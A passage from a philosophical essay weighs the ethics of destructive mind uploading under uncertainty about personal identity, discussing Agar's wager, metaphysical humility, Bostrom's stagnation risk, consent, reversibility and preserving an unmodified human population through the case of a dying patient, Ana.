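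Agar allows an exception for people who are already dying. If Ana has a year left, an upload needs to be worth only 3.3 years to her, even if her chance of surviving it is 30 per cent. But McKenzie and colleagues say preservation would work best if it began before legal death. Ana would then give up her remaining months, and a clinic that wanted a clean scan would have a reason to hurry her.

### Humility and the cost of saying no for ever

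Turner and Schneider respond to the same uncertainty with "metaphysical humility" instead of betting. They point out that enhancements such as uploading closely resemble the thought experiments philosophers have long used to challenge theories of persons. They think there is too much disagreement about those cases for anyone to promise that the procedures would extend life rather than end it. They still see value in further argument and want the public to take part in it. They also warn people not to assume that engineers or business leaders who are excited about a device are experts on whether its users survive.

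That is good advice for someone who can safely wait. It is less useful to a dying patient, who also takes a risk by refusing. It also doesn't favour caution on every view of identity, since someone who believes there is no self would not think their survival was at stake.

A government might respond to the uncertainty by banning uploading permanently, but Bostrom's 2013 classification of existential catastrophes gives a reason to hesitate. It includes permanent stagnation alongside extinction. Humanity stagnates in this sense if it survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could achieve.

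A ban on uploading wouldn't necessarily have this result. A civilization can know how to upload people and choose not to, and there may be other ways to live long and settle distant planets. The danger is greater if enforcing the ban means suppressing most research on brains and computers, or if there could be far more good digital lives than biological ones. An opponent of uploading can also reject Bostrom's idea of a good future, since the word "potential" doesn't imply that a digital future is better.

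Temporary caution loses much less value on Bostrom's view, because a century's pause would use up only one ten-millionth of a billion-year future. For those who count only people now alive, the same pause would lose nearly everything, because almost all of those people would die during it. This disagreement is about whose lives count, so it would remain even if everyone agreed about identity. On either view, a ban that lapses unless each generation renews it is safer than one that nobody can lift. Bostrom argues that because we may be confused about what is valuable, we should protect our ability to find out and change course.

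### If there is no fact to be uncertain about

These calculations assume that uploading either preserves people or kills them. A commenter on *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* on the forum LessWrong rejected that assumption, calling it "fundamentally confused" to assign a probability to whether you will really go on. Parfit would have partly agreed. If asking whether the upload is Ana is like asking whether a revived club is the same club, there may be no fact for the 30 per cent probability to be about. McKenzie and colleagues report that 7.5 per cent of philosophers in the PhilPapers survey said there was no fact of the matter about whether a person survives the teletransporter.

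Suppose the government has a 20 per cent credence that there is no fact about survival, and divides the rest in the old proportions. It then has a 24 per cent credence that everyone would survive, 56 per cent that everyone would die, and 20 per cent that "How many people died?" has no answer. The expected number of definite deaths is 4.48 billion. One could count each unanswerable case as half a death and add another 0.8 billion, but nothing makes a half more accurate than a quarter. If survival comes in degrees, a fraction could be right, but that is a different view from there being no fact about survival, and its defenders would have to explain what the degrees measure.

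If the answer is only a choice of words, one country could record an event as the worst massacre in history, with eight billion deaths, while its neighbour recorded no deaths because it defined death differently. Ana would gain nothing by moving from one country to the other. She already knows that the machine will destroy her brain and start a mind with her memories, and she has to decide how much she cares about each. She might regret her decision, but no hidden fact about survival could make it turn out badly.

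Agar's original wager survives this objection because it depends on whether an upload feels anything, not on a fact about identity. Whether an upload feels anything doesn't seem to be a matter of how we choose to talk. Ana could therefore not mind whether the upload was "really" her and still refuse the scan in case the upload felt nothing.

### Consent, reversal and people who stay as they are

Each account gives a different reason to require consent. For an animalist, consent is the difference between killing Ana and helping her end her life. If a psychological account is right and she survives, scanning her by force would still destroy her body and put her in a place she never chose. If there is no fact about whether she survives, her wishes matter even more, because there is no answer for an expert to discover on her behalf. But if uploading kills, consent doesn't reduce the number of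 deaths, and eight billion volunteers would all die.

Being able to undo a change is valuable only if undoing it brings back what was lost. For Ana's memory implant, that is fairly straightforward on most accounts, but for a destructive scan the accounts disagree. If engineers later built her a new body from the file, someone who thinks psychological continuity can have any reliable cause could say that Ana had moved into the upload and then into the new body. An animalist would say that she had died in the scan and that the clinic had now made a second stranger. Keeping her original body alive makes the change reversible for the animalist, but not on the no-branching view, which implies that she ceased to exist when the upload woke up. Switching off the upload wouldn't restore the earlier situation either, and it would kill someone if the upload is conscious.

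Animalists, and anyone who thinks that humanity needs human bodies, have the strongest reason to want a population of unmodified humans. People who accept the psychological account have less reason, but they should still want one if they have any doubt about consciousness. The population has to be large enough to last, and its members have to be free to leave, because nobody should have to stay mortal as insurance for everyone else.

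Offering destructive scans only to people near death would partly satisfy all of them. Those people have the least to lose, and most would already have had any children they were going to have, so the species could continue even if everyone eventually uploaded. But the uploads would accumulate, and at 60 million a year they would outnumber eight billion people with bodies after about 130 years.

Agar doubts that the two groups could then live together stably. He thinks Hughes's proposal for a democracy that treats all persons equally, however much their abilities differ, might work while the gap in abilities is moderate and fairly constant, but is much less likely to work if one side keeps getting smarter at an increasing rate. If he is right, people who want their descendants to be able to refuse the scan should secure that right early, while those with bodies are still the majority.
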